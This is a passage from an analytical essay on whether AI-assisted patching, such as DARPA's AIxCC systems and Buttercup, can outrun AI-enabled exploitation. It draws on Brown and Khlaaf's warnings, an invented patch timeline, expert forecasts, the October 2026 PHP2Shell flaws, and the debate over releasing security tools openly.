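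In September 2026, at the start of his window, Miessler added a note to the essay. He wrote that attackers still have the edge, now mainly because of the bureaucracy that defenders have to work inside. A company can have the source code, a good model and a correct patch, and still wait weeks for someone to approve the change.

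## What does he fear from AI-enabled exploitation, and can patching outrun it?

Brown's main published fear is of delays like that one. In their 2023 advice to the White House, Brown and Khlaaf warned that LLMs could lower the skill an attacker needs. Their first example was phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious link or revealing a password. An LLM lets the attacker tailor the message to one employee with far less background research, and without the bad spelling and grammar that used to give phishing away.

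Brown and Khlaaf wrote that the exploitation of software was "of deeper concern". They still thought LLMs were bad at finding new flaws, but a known vulnerability comes with a public description and usually a patch that shows which lines of code were wrong. They thought advanced or specialised models might use this information to write exploits quickly, or to adapt old ones to new targets. Attackers with little skill would then have the "speed and scale" to hit systems before anyone patched them. Brown and Khlaaf worried most about critical infrastructure. Two years later, Brown credited AI with giving defenders scale as well.

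They did not predict which side would gain more. But that same month, in *How AI will affect cybersecurity*, their chief executive, Guido, told advisers to a US financial regulator that AI would give attackers the greater advantage in the near term.

### What they wanted done

Brown and Khlaaf wanted government, universities and industry to start by measuring what LLMs could do. At the time, people mostly tested them by hand, one experiment after another. A risk assessment assumes that you know what a system can do and how it fails, and nobody knew that about LLMs. Brown and Khlaaf therefore put measuring capabilities before assessing risks, though they admitted that this order might seem backwards.

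Researchers have since published many such measurements, including the reverse-engineering tests by Spence and colleagues. But there is still no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI attacks or defends, according to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert assessment for US policymakers.

Brown and Khlaaf also asked for money to develop countermeasures, and pointed to DARPA programmes that had made progress against deepfakes. One of their ideas was watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's output. Investigators could use the pattern to trace an exploit to the model that wrote it, and the risk of being traced might deter attackers. This looks like their weakest proposal, because the watermark has to be added when the model runs, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model can leave it out.

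### Forty-five minutes and three weeks

The AIxCC systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. Brown and Khlaaf worried about a later period, from when a flaw becomes public until users have installed the patch. Publishing the patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maintainers fixed.

Suppose Buttercup finds the missing length check in the login server and writes a patch in 45 minutes. The maintainers review it and publish it on day 3. An attacker has a working exploit by day 5. A hospital that runs the server installs the patch on day 24, three weeks after its release. These dates and the variations in the table are invented.

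| What happens | Patch published | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Days exposed to the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine writes the patch in 45 minutes | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 24 | 19 |
| An expert takes two weeks to write it | Day 17 | Day 19 | Day 38 | 19 |
| A machine writes it and the hospital installs it the next day | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 4 | 0 |
| The same, but AI writes the exploit in two hours | Day 3 | Day 3 | Day 4 | About 1 |

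Writing the patch two weeks sooner means the flaw spends two weeks less as a zero-day that an attacker might find independently. But it does not shorten the hospital's 19 days of exposure, because once the patch is out, the hospital's safety depends on how quickly it installs the patch.

A faster attacker makes little difference to the slow hospital, which would be exposed for 21 days instead of 19. The careful hospital is affected more, because installing a patch the next day is no longer quick enough.

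### Organisations that install late

A different problem for the slow hospital is that attacks are getting cheaper. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. It cites a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Some of the others may get automatic updates without such a policy, but the figure doesn't suggest that next-day installation is normal.

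Murphy and Stone argue that many of these companies have been safe because there were more vulnerable targets than skilled people to attack them. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs $5,000 in labour and brings in $2,000 on average. Nobody motivated by money will bother. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the firm becomes worth attacking, although its defences are no worse than before. (These numbers are invented too.)

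They also draw on a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. In that model, extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, because the attacker will probably find flaws the defender has missed. It tends to help the defender when both invest a lot, because the defender can eventually find every flaw in a fixed system. Brown's argument about scale fits the second case. Murphy and Stone object that most companies invest too little to reach that point, and that better tools won't help a company that doesn't use them.

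This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will help defenders in general, though Brown's DEF CON claim was about what the technology can do. Large technology companies can also handle some of the security work for everyone else. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that a small firm that rents its servers from Google benefits from Google's security spending. But the firm still has to look after any software it wrote itself.

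The AIxCC teams have met the same resistance in critical infrastructure. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive in May 2026 that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators. Some of the operators it approached did not understand how the systems would work in their environment, and some thought their human teams were good enough. Others were interested but could not get permission, and Nighswander called this red tape the biggest limitation so far.

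Operators are also cautious for a technical reason, since they often run customised equipment on which patches are hard to test. Carney, who ran AIxCC, spends much of his time with operators discussing its systems' ability to check their own patches. That ability should help somewhat. Buttercup can show that a patched login server still passes its project's tests, but not that a hospital's drug pumps will still connect to the server.

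Carney also expects operators to benefit indirectly, because their suppliers use many of the open-source packages that the AIxCC teams are fixing. Suppliers would still have to ship the new versions, and operators would have to install them. Brown told OpenSSF that his team had focused more on individual users than on deploying Buttercup inside organisations, and he invited organisations to ask for help.

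### Which side gains, and when

Other security experts worry about the stage before a patch exists. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) interviews Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant; Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies; and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command. They said AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Stamos said AI companies had a backlog of thousands of bugs that they lacked the capacity to verify or patch. Mandia predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two".

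Mandia now runs an AI security company, so he has something to gain from alarm. But Stamos made predictions specific enough to check. He said that once Chinese open models caught up with the American models of March 2026, any teenager could have the abilities of an elite researcher. By October, a system built on the freely downloadable DeepSeek V4 Pro was reporting flaws that were nearly all real, but we can't infer from that how well such models write exploits.

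Buttercup could help clear a backlog like the one Stamos describes, but people would still have to review its patches.

Perri Adams, who launched AIxCC at DARPA, is more optimistic about defenders. *Perri Adams on Proof Engines* (2026), a May episode of the Security Conversations podcast, includes a segment called "Why this is bigger for defense than for offense". The episode covers proof engines, which can check a mathematical proof that code has a certain property, and the case for building security checks into the AI tools that write code.

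Such methods seem to suit defenders. An attacker has little use for a proof that a program is safe, and users don't have to install a patch for a flaw that programmers catch before release. Alexei Bulazel, the senior cyber official on the US National Security Council, told DEF CON in August 2025 that AI would help defenders more than attackers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's NSC cyber lead says AI key to future of cyberdefense* (2025). He expected it to help developers catch flaws they might otherwise miss. The difficulty is the software people already use. Stamos thinks the industry may have to rebuild much of it, and said nobody was doing so.

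Maschmeyer reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Deception and Detection*. He argues that attacks need creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defence needs pattern recognition, which they do well. This may be true of long spying operations, but it is less reassuring about Brown and Khlaaf's deeper concern, because breaking into a server that is missing a published patch may not require deceiving anyone.

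In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine published arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. He concludes in his summary for CSET that there is "no single answer". Defenders could gain more from AI because they can put delays and obstacles in an attacker's way. But he calls their advantage "far from guaranteed", because the AI would have to be reliable and defenders would have to keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security were more pessimistic in *Tipping the Scales* (September 2025). They warned that new developments might help attackers disproportionately, and listed the growing cost of running the best models among the reasons.

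The National Academies expect attackers to benefit more from AI in the near term, because it can easily speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people. Installing patches is harder to speed up, since teams have to coordinate and take care not to break things. In the longer term, they think AI could continuously monitor, test and repair an organisation's systems. This would give defenders the advantage, because they can see their own systems better than outsiders can.

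These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Mandia was also talking about the next year or two. None of them gives a good reason to expect the change by a particular date.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, provided a real test of whether patching can outrun AI-enabled exploitation. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) dates the breakthrough to early August 2026, when the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to work out how an attacker could seize control of a PHP server. OpenAI says that AI found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in that account, but the known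 dates are consistent with it.

In Willison's (2026) timeline, the security firm Wiz reported the flaws to PHP's security team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the reports and began work on a coordinated fix on 21 September, then released it on 21 October. The fix came 58 days after the report, and nearly half of that time passed before work on it began.

The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Pearlman. Buttercup wrote the longest patch in AIxCC, which was a little over 300 lines. We can therefore infer little about a repair of this size from the competition's 45-minute average.

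News of the flaws also got out early. Their reference numbers appeared on forums the day before the release, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy systems on 17 October, according to a statement collected by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. Website owners had no patch to install until four days after that, so writing it sooner would have helped.

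*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that widespread exploitation attempts began shortly after the release. Website owners around the world hurried to patch, and some took their sites offline until they had. In late October, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoys but no real breaches. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the exploit as ravaging servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* and Whittaker support Sanabria's account. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

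Defenders seem to have won this race, partly because AI gave friendly researchers a head start. They were also lucky. Sanabria says the flaws were very tricky to exploit and that none of the public exploits seemed to work. Brown and Khlaaf were worried about models that would remove this difficulty. Calif's work suggests that AI can already help experts overcome it, since the work produced working exploits for bugs that nobody had been able to exploit two years earlier.

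Patches have not reached every system. The October release covered PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, and Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions. Sanabria adds that old home routers and office equipment contain PHP, though he considers these low risk as long as they are not exposed to untrusted networks.

### When patching breaks things

Installing every patch immediately would shorten the exposure, but a faulty patch that everyone installed at once could cause widespread damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, which added detection rules rather than fixing a vulnerability, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

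A hospital might therefore reasonably test a patch before installing it. Some of the three weeks in the invented timeline would be bureaucracy, and some would be testing to keep the hospital running. AI could probably shorten both, but AIxCC did not test this.

### Giving the tools away

Attackers can download Buttercup as easily as defenders can. Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools offer security professionals a significant opportunity but could also give attackers an advantage if they "get access to the same data". Attackers always have that access when the software is open source. Buttercup is also in some tension with Brown's own warning, because a laptop program that finds flaws automatically lowers the skill needed to find them.

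DARPA made publishing the competition versions a condition of taking part in AIxCC, whose organisers wanted to speed up the distribution and use of the technology. But Brown's team chose to build the laptop version, and he told OpenSSF that they had reduced the barriers to using it to "the absolute minimum level". He said Trail of Bits wants its work to be "a rising tide that raises all ships" for the infrastructure that everyone depends on. He also began his research career with tools that other people had made public.

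He does not appear to have answered the misuse objection in public. He does not mention misuse in the August 2025 post announcing Trail of Bits' release of Buttercup, and OpenSSF's interviewer did not ask about it. His closest argument on record is from 2023, when he and Khlaaf opposed a general licensing scheme for AI systems because it would heavily impede software as a whole. That argument was about regulating AI and doesn't settle whether to publish a tool that finds flaws.

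Guido said in 2023 that attempts to restrict access to models would not work because capable open-source ones already existed. The National Academies partly agree. They think restrictions might give defenders some time but are unlikely to last as the technology spreads.

According to Schneier in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. This gives the makers of widely used software time to fix flaws first, but leaves out most small maintainers, whom Buttercup was meant to reach.

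The two choices are easier to reconcile given what each system produces. Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. Buttercup produces an input that triggers a flaw and a patch that maintainers can use, but an attacker would still have to write the exploit. That makes a fairly strong case for publishing Buttercup. Trail of Bits may make a similar distinction, since Sanabria reports, apparently at second hand, that the company had a working exploit for the PHP flaws and did not release it.

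Publishing a tool still helps only those who use it. An attacker can start using it the day it is released, while many of the infrastructure operators Nighswander describes are waiting for permission.
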